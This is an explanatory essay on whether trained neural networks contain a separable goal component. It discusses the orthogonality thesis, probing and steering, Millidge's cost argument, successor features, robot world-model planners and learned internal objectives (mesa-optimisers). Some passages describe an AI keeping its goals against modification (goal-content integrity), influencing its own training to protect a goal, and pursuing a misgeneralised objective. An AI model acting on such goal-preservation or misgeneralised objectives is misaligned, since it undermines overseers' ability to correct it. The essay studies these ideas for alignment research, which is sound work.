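# Whether trained neural networks have a separable goal component

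## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and what a separable goal component would be

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI use the thesis, because if it is true, nobody can count on a machine to acquire decent values merely by becoming more intelligent.

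A separable goal component is a part of a system that determines what the system pursues and that someone could change without changing the system's skills. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a goal slot. People often picture the orthogonality thesis as describing a mind with such a part, so that the same general skill could serve whatever goal was put in. Critics object that deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, does not produce minds like this. Whether that objection damages the thesis depends on what the thesis commits its defenders to, which is less than the picture suggests.

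### Neural networks, probes and steering

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers it receives and passes it on. The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Its activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training is finished. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which the computer measures the error in the network's output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the features that a network uses come from this process and are not written by engineers.

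In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a rule called the reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Training produces a policy, which maps what the network observes to what it does. The reward function is part of the training program, and the finished network need not contain a copy of it. Developers of large language models first pre-train them on an enormous body of text, then shape how they respond in post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback.

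Researchers who want to know what a network represents often begin with a linear probe, a classifier trained to detect one property from the network's activations. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, the probe is a list of coefficients *w*, and the weighted sum *w·h* should be high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Steering uses a direction like *w* to change the network's behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of it to *h* while the network runs and observes the effect on the output.

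### Bostrom's thesis and its small print

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include moral insight. He then asks the reader to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, in which every point stands for a logically possible artificial agent. An agent devoted to counting the grains of sand on one island, or to maximising the number of paperclips, could be as intelligent as any other. The thesis takes its name from this graph, which is probably also the source of much of the confusion about it. The graph shows the range of possible minds rather than the internal structure of any one of them.

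Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated motivations, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His more relevant qualification here is that an agent may count as having a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. A goal could meet this condition whether it was spread throughout those processes or stored in a separate component.

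The two-part picture goes back to David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom says that the thesis can draw support from Hume's view but does not presuppose it, and he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some agents might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever their beliefs recommend. High intelligence might not bring with it any of the beliefs that supposedly motivate on their own. The third possibility, the most interesting for trained networks, is that a system of arbitrarily high intelligence might be so alien that it contains "no clear functional analogues" of beliefs and desires. The thesis would still hold if someone could build such systems to pursue any given final goal, so it could apply to a mind without a separable goal component.

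Bostrom adds in a footnote that the logical possibility of most combinations of goal and intelligence does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who already knew how to build "the intelligence part". That phrase suggests an agent with separate parts for intelligence and goals, which the thesis does not require. Showing that nobody can exchange the goals of trained networks without wrecking the networks would therefore not refute Bostrom's claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis in similarly limited terms, saying that the fact that people have trained a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The thesis therefore assigns no probability to any goal in any system that anyone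 is likely to build.

### Armstrong's argument for agents without a utility function

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, gave the fullest early defence of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* (2013). He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being less efficient, and others are so complicated that just consulting them would cripple the agent. Apart from these exceptions, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense", so his claim doesn't cover what happens to a particular agent's goal as the agent gets smarter.

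Armstrong defines goals by behaviour. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream among its goals. The definition doesn't refer to the agent's internal structure, and Armstrong explicitly says it could cover neural networks and evolved algorithms.

A utility function is a formula that gives each outcome a score, and a classical rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. If programmers write the function into such an agent, Armstrong says, the thesis is "trivially true", because they could substitute another function and keep the same planning and data analysis. This agent has a separable goal component by construction. Armstrong says that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans do not work like that, so he sets this case aside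 and tries to defend the thesis in these "harder circumstances".

Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives and that no real computer could run. Since AIXI works with any reward signal, some theoretical agent exists for any measurable goal *G*. To extend this to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like being to design one. Anyone who denies that an efficient real-world agent with goal *G* can exist has to say that this designer would fail, that a highly motivated human society with a million years to try would fail, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train such an agent.

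The next stage of the argument concerns AIs of human ability. Human motivations vary enormously, and if people can build human-level AI, they can presumably give it human-like goals. They could go further by combining algorithms. One subroutine might measure progress towards *G* and punish or erase the rest of the system when progress stalls. If the overriding goal of the rest is its own survival, the whole system will work towards *G*.

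For superhuman systems, Armstrong argues from the idea of an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If a human-level AI with goal *G* asks an oracle about the consequences of each option and picks the best one for *G*, the pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal *G*. Anyone who rejects this has to hold that nobody can ever repurpose a superintelligence's skill at planning.

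These are good arguments for existence, but in the oracle and punishing-subroutine cases the goal is in a distinct part because the imagined builders added it from outside. These cases don't show whether a single network, trained as one piece, has a distinct part that holds its goal. Only one of Armstrong's suggestions involves changing an existing mind. It is to take an AI modelled on a devoted charity worker and edit its goals so that "saving lives" becomes "maximising the number of paperclips". That edit would need something like a separable goal component, and Armstrong calls the suggestion "more speculative". Armstrong also says that the paper's results make the thesis likelier for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it.

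### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, splits the thesis in two. Suppose aliens offered to pay humanity well for every paperclip. People would then need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. Neither task is especially hard. The weak form of the thesis is that, because the problem is tractable, the space of possible designs contains an agent that pursues paperclips without being paid. The strong form is that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". For any function *U* that scores outcomes, an agent that wants high scores faces no difficulty beyond working out which policies lead to them.

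The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being too unintelligent to notice how pointless they are, while an agent paid to make paperclips had no such limitation. But like the weak form, it is a claim that "at least one possible agent" exists, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that it does not apply to every architecture or every way of constructing agents. His example is AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI. Its goals can only be direct functions of its own sensory data, and it would be hard to rework it to have the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. So if it also turned out to be hard to give trained networks some goals, that alone would not refute either form.

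The strong form claims more than Bostrom's in one respect. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be undermined if an agent had special trouble continuing to pursue *U*, or designing a successor that would pursue *U*. The usual argument that it would have no such trouble uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and does not want them. Bostrom makes the same point, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them from being changed.

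These arguments show that an agent would have a motive to keep its goal, but not that it would be able to. If the weights that carry an agent's goal also carried its skills, further training that improved the skills might change the goal, even if the agent wanted to keep it. Yudkowsky reports a related doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it a serious possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some tractable utility functions can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing resources. Jessica Taylor objects to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis because, she argues, agents do not divide neatly into values and beliefs.

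### Which claims need the component

The claim that at least one possible agent could combine great intelligence with a strange goal does not require a separable goal component, because any such agent would make the claim true, whatever its internal structure. The practical warning usually drawn from the thesis, that developers should not expect capability to bring good values with it, does not require one either.

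Other claims that are often called the orthogonality thesis do require a separable goal component. One is that a developer could easily give a finished, capable system a different goal. This is a claim about the system's internals, and it is true only if changing the goal leaves the system's skills mostly intact. Another is that a system's goal, once set early in training, will stay the same as the system grows more capable. This requires something in the network that further training for skill leaves unchanged, unless the system can influence its own training to protect its goal. Forecasts about AI rely heavily on claims like these, but Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments that capable agents with almost any goal could exist do not support them.

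### Shared origin and shared representation

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen makes a recent version of the objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguing that language models learn values and knowledge together from the same human texts. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", he says, a model will produce something like "morally wrong", because the people who wrote its training data would have. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. He compares them with living organisms, whose values evolution has distributed throughout the body rather than gathered into "some separate 'value' module".

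Heylighen also argues that this has to be so. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, and no physical computer could score them all against a utility function. Learned values narrow the possibilities to the relevant ones. This is a strong argument against an agent that enumerates every option, but it doesn't rule out one that uses a learned sense of plausibility to generate a few options and some other criterion to choose between them.

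Objections of this sort conflate shared origin with shared representation. Goals and skills have a shared origin if the same training on the same data produced both, which is plainly true of many trained networks. They have a shared representation if they use the same internal machinery, so that altering one always alters the other. Only shared representation would rule out a separable goal component, and it does not follow from shared origin. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce a single error, but we cannot infer from that alone how the resulting network organises what it has learned.

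In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied small networks that had all learned the same eleven cognitive tasks. They focused on two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. Their standard for separateness was double dissociation, borrowed from neuroscience: damaging one part should impair the first task but not the second, and damaging another part should do the reverse.

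In networks with one common type of unit (tanh), most units contributed to both tasks, and knocking out the units that looked specialised produced no double dissociation, a score of 0.00 on the researchers' index. They then looked for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations. Each direction can involve every unit a little. Removing subspaces found by rotating the axes gave a score of 0.37, and removing those found with a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. So the two functions could be separated to a considerable degree, even though they had the same training history and used largely the same neurons.

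The result refutes an inference but doesn't settle the question about goals. The separation was partial, and networks with a different type of unit (softplus) scored between 0.59 and 0.73. Saha and colleagues also chose two tasks that share no computational requirements, whereas a goal and the skill that serves it have to work together on every decision, which may make them harder to separate.

Separate origins also don't imply separate components. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training and much of its manner in post-training, so the origins of the two are at least partly separate. But post-training usually adjusts the same weights that pre-training set, so the two may be thoroughly entangled in the trained network. Finding out whether they are requires examining the network's internals.

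### Three tests

If a trained network that competently pursues a goal has a separable goal component, it would pass three tests. Researchers could read the goal from the network's internals, changing the goal would redirect competent behaviour towards a different one, and the network's skills would survive the change. Passing one of these tests is poor evidence that a network would pass the others.

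Reading is the easiest, but a network may represent a fact without using it to choose what to do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They caution that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from its presence. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), one probe accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in a behavioural trait (R² = 0.795), yet steering along its direction had no effect. A probe for another trait, with almost exactly the same accuracy, steered the model successfully. A failed probe also proves little, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

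A direction that detects a signal well can be a poor one to steer along. In a simple example, one unit's activation is a signal plus noise, and a second unit's activation is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise. But the signal affects only the first unit, so steering along the detector's direction also changes the second unit unnecessarily.

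Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three language models. They tested a continuous range of directions, from a probe corrected for noise to the plain difference between the average activations of two classes of text, and used each direction for both probing and steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was nearer the plain difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The two uses are partly compatible, however. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes confined to directions with a large downstream effect steered better than ordinary probes, with median gains from 17 per cent in one model to 118 per cent in another, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

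To redirect an agent, an intervention must make it reach a new target, by means that suit that target, from a variety of starting points, which is Armstrong's criterion for having a goal. An intervention that merely stops the agent from reaching its old target may have broken the agent, and damage almost anywhere could do that. A change in beliefs can also look like a change in goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone puts the pizza down in traffic, although its goal hasn't changed.

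Adding a direction to a network's activations and removing it can also lead to different conclusions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase their representation of which language they were using. Similarly, a researcher who can change a network's goal by adding a direction may have found only one of the places where the network represents that goal.

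Whether an agent's skills survive a change of goal has to be measured separately. Sadeghi and Becker compared their steering directions at a fixed side effect, defined as the average shift in a model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. They warn that equal shifts on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on a particular task. A test for a goal component should therefore compare the agent's competence at the old goal before the change with its competence at the new goal afterwards, on tasks of similar difficulty. The answer will usually be a matter of degree, and it may differ between a goal that a user supplies in the input for one task and a disposition that training has fixed across all tasks.

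The clearest prediction of Heylighen's version of the objection is that forcing a language model to maximise one fixed quantity would make it less creative and less adaptive, and so less intelligent, even when the task is producing paperclips.

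## A planner with a replaceable reward function and a policy trained for one reward

Heylighen predicts what a fixed goal would do to a language model. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more general argument about computation. Millidge accepts that an agent can have a goal that anyone could replace at any moment, but claims that such an agent has to learn and compute much more than one specialised for a single goal, so developers will usually build something less flexible. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later used this argument in a dispute over whether trained networks have internal objectives.

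### The cost of keeping the goal separate

Millidge starts with a model-based planner, an agent that has a separable goal component. It consists of a world model that predicts what would follow from an action, a reward function that scores the predicted outcomes, and a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one with the best score. Someone could replace the reward function and keep everything else, just as they could replace the utility function written into Armstrong's agent. Millidge thinks people who wrote about advanced AI before deep learning generally assumed intelligence would work like this.

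The planner's flexibility requires a lot of computation at every decision. With ten possible actions and plans ten steps long, there are ten billion sequences. A good search skips most of them, but it still has to run the world model many times before each move. Much of reinforcement learning avoids this by training a policy that acts without searching. In an earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls this amortised optimisation, because it spreads the large, one-time computation of training over all later decisions. Each decision then takes a single pass through the network. In effect, the policy stores the results of planning for the reward function used in training, and those results may be useless for a different one.

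A planner's world model can also limit which new rewards it can pursue. If developers train a whole network on one reward, as they did in the original deep Q-learning systems, the network learns only what helps to earn that reward. If the colour of an object never affected the score, training would not encourage the network to represent colour, and a planner that relied on this network could not pursue a later reward that depended on colour. Millidge says that nobody can recover such information. This is true if only the goal changes, but further training in the same environment could supply it.

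A fully flexible system must therefore learn facts that are irrelevant to its current goal but might matter for another, and it must do without shortcuts that work for only one task. Millidge presents this as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly the result that no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem gives limited support, because the goals people might want to give a machine are a small and highly structured subset of all possible goals. Millidge regards the important question as how steeply the disadvantages of flexibility increase over the range of goals that matter, and leaves it open.

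Many systems fall between the two extremes. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves, using trained networks to suggest promising ones and evaluate positions. According to the earlier essay, humans also do both, acting mostly from habit on familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and difficult. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mainly on stored solutions, but is very uncertain about this.

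### An example with cheese and water

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to cheese in one step. Right leads to a junction with two exits. Exit A leads to cheese, and exit B leads to water. The episode ends when the agent reaches the cheese or the water. Rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step, so a reward of 1 that takes *n* steps to reach is worth 0.9^*n*.

If only cheese earns a reward, going left is worth 0.9, and going right and taking exit A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner and a well-trained policy will both go left. If the reward then changes so that water is worth 1 and cheese is worth 0, the planner searches again, finds that going right and taking exit B is worth 0.81 and everything else is worth 0, and goes right. The trained policy still goes left and gets nothing, because it doesn't use a reward function when it acts and so has none to replace.

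The planner succeeds only because its world model includes exit B. If the world model had been trained on data from an agent that always went left, it would have no information about the junction, and changing the reward would not help. A replaceable goal is useful only if the rest of the agent has information about things that were irrelevant to the old goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this requirement. They considered policies that take a goal as an input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals. They assumed that the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. Suppose that an action has probability *P* of leading from one state to another. They showed that anyone with access to the policy can work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

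√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one, if it can handle 201 sub-goals. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

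This supports Millidge's claim that flexibility requires broad knowledge of the environment. An agent that can pursue many long-term goals must learn how its environment works. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode any of these probabilities. Their main theorem applies to fully observed environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, which could be spread throughout the network. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate world model or uses one to plan.

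### Successor features

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed a method that falls between the planner and the fixed policy. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step. In the example, the features *φ* are (1, 0) when the agent reaches cheese, (0, 1) when it reaches water and (0, 0) otherwise. The weights *w* represent the goal, so they are (1, 0) for an agent that wants cheese and (0, 1) for one that wants water. Barreto and colleagues give a similar example of an animal whose desire for food and water changes as it becomes hungry or thirsty.

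The value *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a given policy. Since each reward is *φ·w* and *w* stays the same throughout, *w* can come outside the sum:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *ψ*(*s*,*a*)·*w*

Here *ψ*(*s*,*a*), the successor features, is the discounted amount of each feature the agent can expect to encounter. (Barreto and colleagues do not discount the reward from the first step, so their values would all be larger than these by the same factor, but the actions would rank the same.) The goal is now a short list of numbers that anyone can read and overwrite, and the agent can compute each action's value for a new goal with one multiplication and no search.

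However, *ψ* depends on the policy that the agent follows after its first action. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also points to this dependence. Suppose the agent learned *ψ* while following a policy for cheese, which always takes exit A at the junction. The values are then as follows.

| Action | *ψ* (cheese, water) | Value when the goal is cheese | Value when the goal is water |
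|---|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right from the start | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Exit A from the junction | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Exit B from the junction | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 |

When the goal changes to water, both first moves have a value of 0. Going right could lead to water, but the stored *ψ* for going right was calculated on the assumption that the agent would then take exit A, so it contains no water. An agent placed at the junction would correctly choose exit B, but an agent at the start would reach water only if it happened to break the tie by going right. The goal is a completely separate term in the formula, but the stored *ψ* still depends on the old goal.

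Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing successor features for several policies. The agent uses the new *w* to evaluate every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. If one of the stored policies takes exit B, going right has a value of 0.81 for water, so the agent goes right. They prove that, if the stored values are accurate, the agent does at least as well on the new goal as it would by following any one of the stored policies.

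They also prove a limit on how far this behaviour can fall short of the best behaviour for the new goal. The limit is proportional to the distance between the new *w* and the nearest *w* for which the agent already has a policy. In the example, if the agent has only the cheese policy and the new goal is water, the distance is √2 and the limit is about 28. This guarantees nothing, because no behaviour in this environment can earn more than 1. For a limit of 0.1, the agent would need a policy for a goal within 0.005 of the new one.

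These are worst-case limits, and the method did much better in experiments. In one, an agent collected objects in a set of four rooms while the rewards for three classes of object changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight positions on which it had not trained. Both agents had several policies to draw on, and the new goals were combinations of features they already had. The method makes it easy to exchange goals within a related family, but the agent must first learn policies that cover the family.

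### Orthogonality in design and at runtime

Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where people could build an AI to pursue any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. The argument about how much computation orthogonality requires applies only to the second. Millidge first made this distinction in a footnote, but moved it into the main text after a reader objected that the possibility of designing such systems had always been the core of the thesis. Millidge also suggested "well-factoredness" as a possible name for the runtime property.

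Another reader made a similar objection, which is right about Bostrom's and Armstrong's versions because both are claims about which agents could exist. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* interprets the classic arguments the same way and describes "orthogonality" as a poor name for such a weak claim.

Even Yudkowsky's strong form is compatible with Millidge's argument. An agent trained from the start to make paperclips could have an efficient policy for making them and a world model specialised for that purpose. Millidge gives no reason to think that this agent would be less efficient than one trained to cure diseases. The argument does count against the idea that a developer could easily give either agent the other's goal after training.

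*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that an agent that keeps the same goal would face a different burden. As the agent learned more about physics, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in its new understanding of the world, and resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay predicts that agents that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this burden and outcompete it. If the burden were large and unavoidable, it would be a problem for the strong form. However, the essay doesn't estimate how large it would be, and concedes that an agent with a simple goal might gain control before the competition had any effect.

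In a further reply to Millidge, one reader suggested that foundation models, large models trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data, and so almost any goal a human might have. The reader thought this would be most true before developers trained such a model to achieve particular outcomes, but that some of the flexibility would probably survive that training. There is good reason to expect this flexibility, because a model has to learn facts and methods useful for many different aims to predict text by people who have those aims. Pre-training has therefore already done much of the extra work that Millidge describes, and a user can then supply a goal as an instruction. This doesn't show that anyone can easily change the model's standing dispositions, and it gives little evidence about goals that no human would have.

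Another reader drew a less comforting conclusion from the argument that it is easier to give an agent goals close to its training than other goals. If that is right, it should be easy to give a chat model friendly conversational goals and hard to make it seek power, while the reverse would be true for an agent trained on long strategy games. On this view, aligning AI systems with human values would become harder as developers relied more on training agents to plan over long periods.

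### Planners that take a goal as an image

Several recent robotics systems have the structure that Millidge calls expensive, and they give some idea of the resources it requires. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how a robot arm's actions would change those numbers, using less than 62 hours of robot video with no rewards or task labels. They call the resulting world model V-JEPA 2-AC.

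To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder converts it to a list of numbers *z*_g, and a search procedure looks for actions that minimise

|*P*(actions; current state) − *z*_g|,

where *P* is the world model's prediction and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Changing the goal means supplying a different picture, and none of the weights change.

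Assran and colleagues tested the same weights on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Averaged across the laboratories, the success rates were 100 per cent for moving the arm to a target position, 65 per cent for grasping a cup, 25 per cent for grasping a box, 80 per cent for picking up the cup and putting it somewhere else, and 65 per cent for doing the same with the box. Octo, a policy that also accepted a picture of the goal but did not plan, matched the planner at reaching but succeeded in only 15 per cent of trials at picking up and moving the cup and 10 per cent with the box. The planner therefore remained useful when the goal changed, but its success rate depended heavily on the new goal.

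Each action took 16 seconds of computation, because the search tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. A pick-and-place task of 18 actions therefore took almost five minutes of computation. A planner that used a large video-generating model instead of V-JEPA 2-AC needed four minutes per action. The pick-and-place task also required two additional pictures of intermediate stages, and the robot switched between them on a fixed schedule. Without these pictures, the search has to look further ahead, which exponentially increases the number of possible plans and lets errors in the world model's predictions accumulate.

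Changing the target picture is a fairly mild change of goal, since the task is still to make the world match a picture. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a bigger change in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained a world model on recordings of a dot moving around two rooms, and a planner used it to reach chosen positions. They then added a second dot that chased the first, and reversed the sign of the planner's objective so that it maximised the distance from the pursuer's position. The planner could evade the pursuer with no further training. The study's goal-conditioned policies could not attempt this task, because the only goals they accept as input are positions to reach. Another trained policy, HILP, could move in any requested direction within its learned representation. When Sobal and colleagues reversed that direction, HILP evaded the pursuer less well than the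 planner did.

In the same study, with plentiful, good-quality data, the planner reached its target in 79.6 per cent of trials, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the five trained policies, and it was about 100 times slower to run. When no recorded path went through the door between the rooms, the planner succeeded in 34.4 per cent of trials and the four goal-conditioned policies in 8.4 to 26.3 per cent, while HILP still succeeded every time. These results fit Millidge's account of the trade-off, at least in a very simple environment. The trained policies were faster and better at the task they had learned, but most of them did worse than the planner when the test differed from their training.

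As in Armstrong's oracle example, the goal in all these planners is separable because the builders kept it outside the trained network. The separation is incomplete, however, because the same encoder processes both the current observation and the goal, as *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes for another such system. If the encoder has learned to ignore some detail, no picture can give the planner a goal that depends on that detail. Millidge's point about lost information therefore applies here too, although an encoder trained without any reward is less likely to discard what a particular goal would need.

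The planner also needs a measure of how close a predicted outcome is to the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the usual measure for its planner as the average squared difference over 256 image patches, each represented by 1,280 numbers. Every patch counts, so the background can affect the score even if the user cares only about one object. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) says that people wrote the measure by hand after training in every deployed world model of this type. It proposes deriving the measure from the world model's own training, by using the model to estimate how likely the goal is if the robot takes a given series of actions. The user would still supply the goal separately, but the measure would track progress toward it only over a range that depended on how long the model had trained.

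Developers can reduce the computation needed for planning by adding a stored policy, as AlphaGo's developers did. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a single network of about 17 million parameters with two branches. One branch predicts the results of actions and receives no information about the goal. The other is a policy that receives the goal and proposes actions. To plan, the system takes several proposals from the policy, predicts their results, and adjusts the actions to bring the predicted result closer to the goal.

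Fu and colleagues compared LeWAM with a planner that used the world model from *LeWorldModel* (2026) and started its search from random actions. *LeWorldModel* describes its system's planning as limited to short horizons. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials and the other planner in 50.9 per cent. On four of the tasks, LeWAM also produced 32 times as many plans per second, partly because of its learned proposals and partly because it refined them more efficiently. When the goal was 100 steps away, LeWAM's success rate on those four tasks fell to 46.2 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for the other planner.

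So a planner can use much less computation and still accept new goals. But the goal enters LeWAM in two places, as the target the planner uses to judge predicted results and as an input to the policy, which has learned only to reach goals. If someone reversed the sign of the planner's objective, as Sobal and colleagues did, the search would still start from the policy's proposals for reaching the state it was supposed to avoid. The planner also penalises large departures from those proposals, so a developer who wanted the robot to avoid something would probably have to retrain the policy or go back to a slower search without it.

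## Agents that search over plans, and the dispute over learned internal objectives

In LeWAM and the other robot planners, engineers wrote the search procedure and a user supplied the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asks whether training could produce a network that searches this way without being designed to. Such a network would choose between options by a criterion that no engineer had written, which would be an obvious place to look for a separable goal component.

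### Learned internal objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, because gradient descent searched for weights that classify well and the finished network only applies them.

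If gradient descent produces a network that also searches, there are two optimisers, the training process and the network. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* being a proposed opposite of *meta*) and the criterion it uses its mesa-objective. "Learned internal objective" is a plainer name for the mesa-objective. They stress that "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

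A learned internal objective has to agree with the reward function only in situations that came up in training. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red and nothing else is, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that searched for routes to red things would earn as much as an agent that searched for routes to doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that searched for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

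Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this internal objective from the behavioural objective, roughly the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Anything, even a bottle cap, trivially has the behavioural objective of behaving as it does. They expect the behaviour of a system that searches to usually look like a coherent attempt to achieve its internal objective. In a footnote they call this an assumption and say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

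The definition also depends on a clear idea of what counts as search. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that some algorithms clearly count, but that there seem to be many more possible search algorithms than the usual examples suggest. A researcher who looks inside a network for a list of scored plans could easily miss a search that works differently.

### When training would favour search

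Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so a network that learned the game would gain nothing by searching. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes worthwhile when the situations are too varied for training to prepare an answer to each. They illustrate this with a toy model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. If building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training, the total applied to each situation is

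(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Training has to divide its tuning among all the situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to each one. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best *x* is 5, and search adds 5 bits per situation to the 997.5 from tuning. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone would give only 10 bits per situation, and the best choice is to use all of *P* to build a search with *x* = 100. The model exaggerates the advantage of search, since real situations have a lot in common and a habit that works in one often works in others. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes questionable assumptions.

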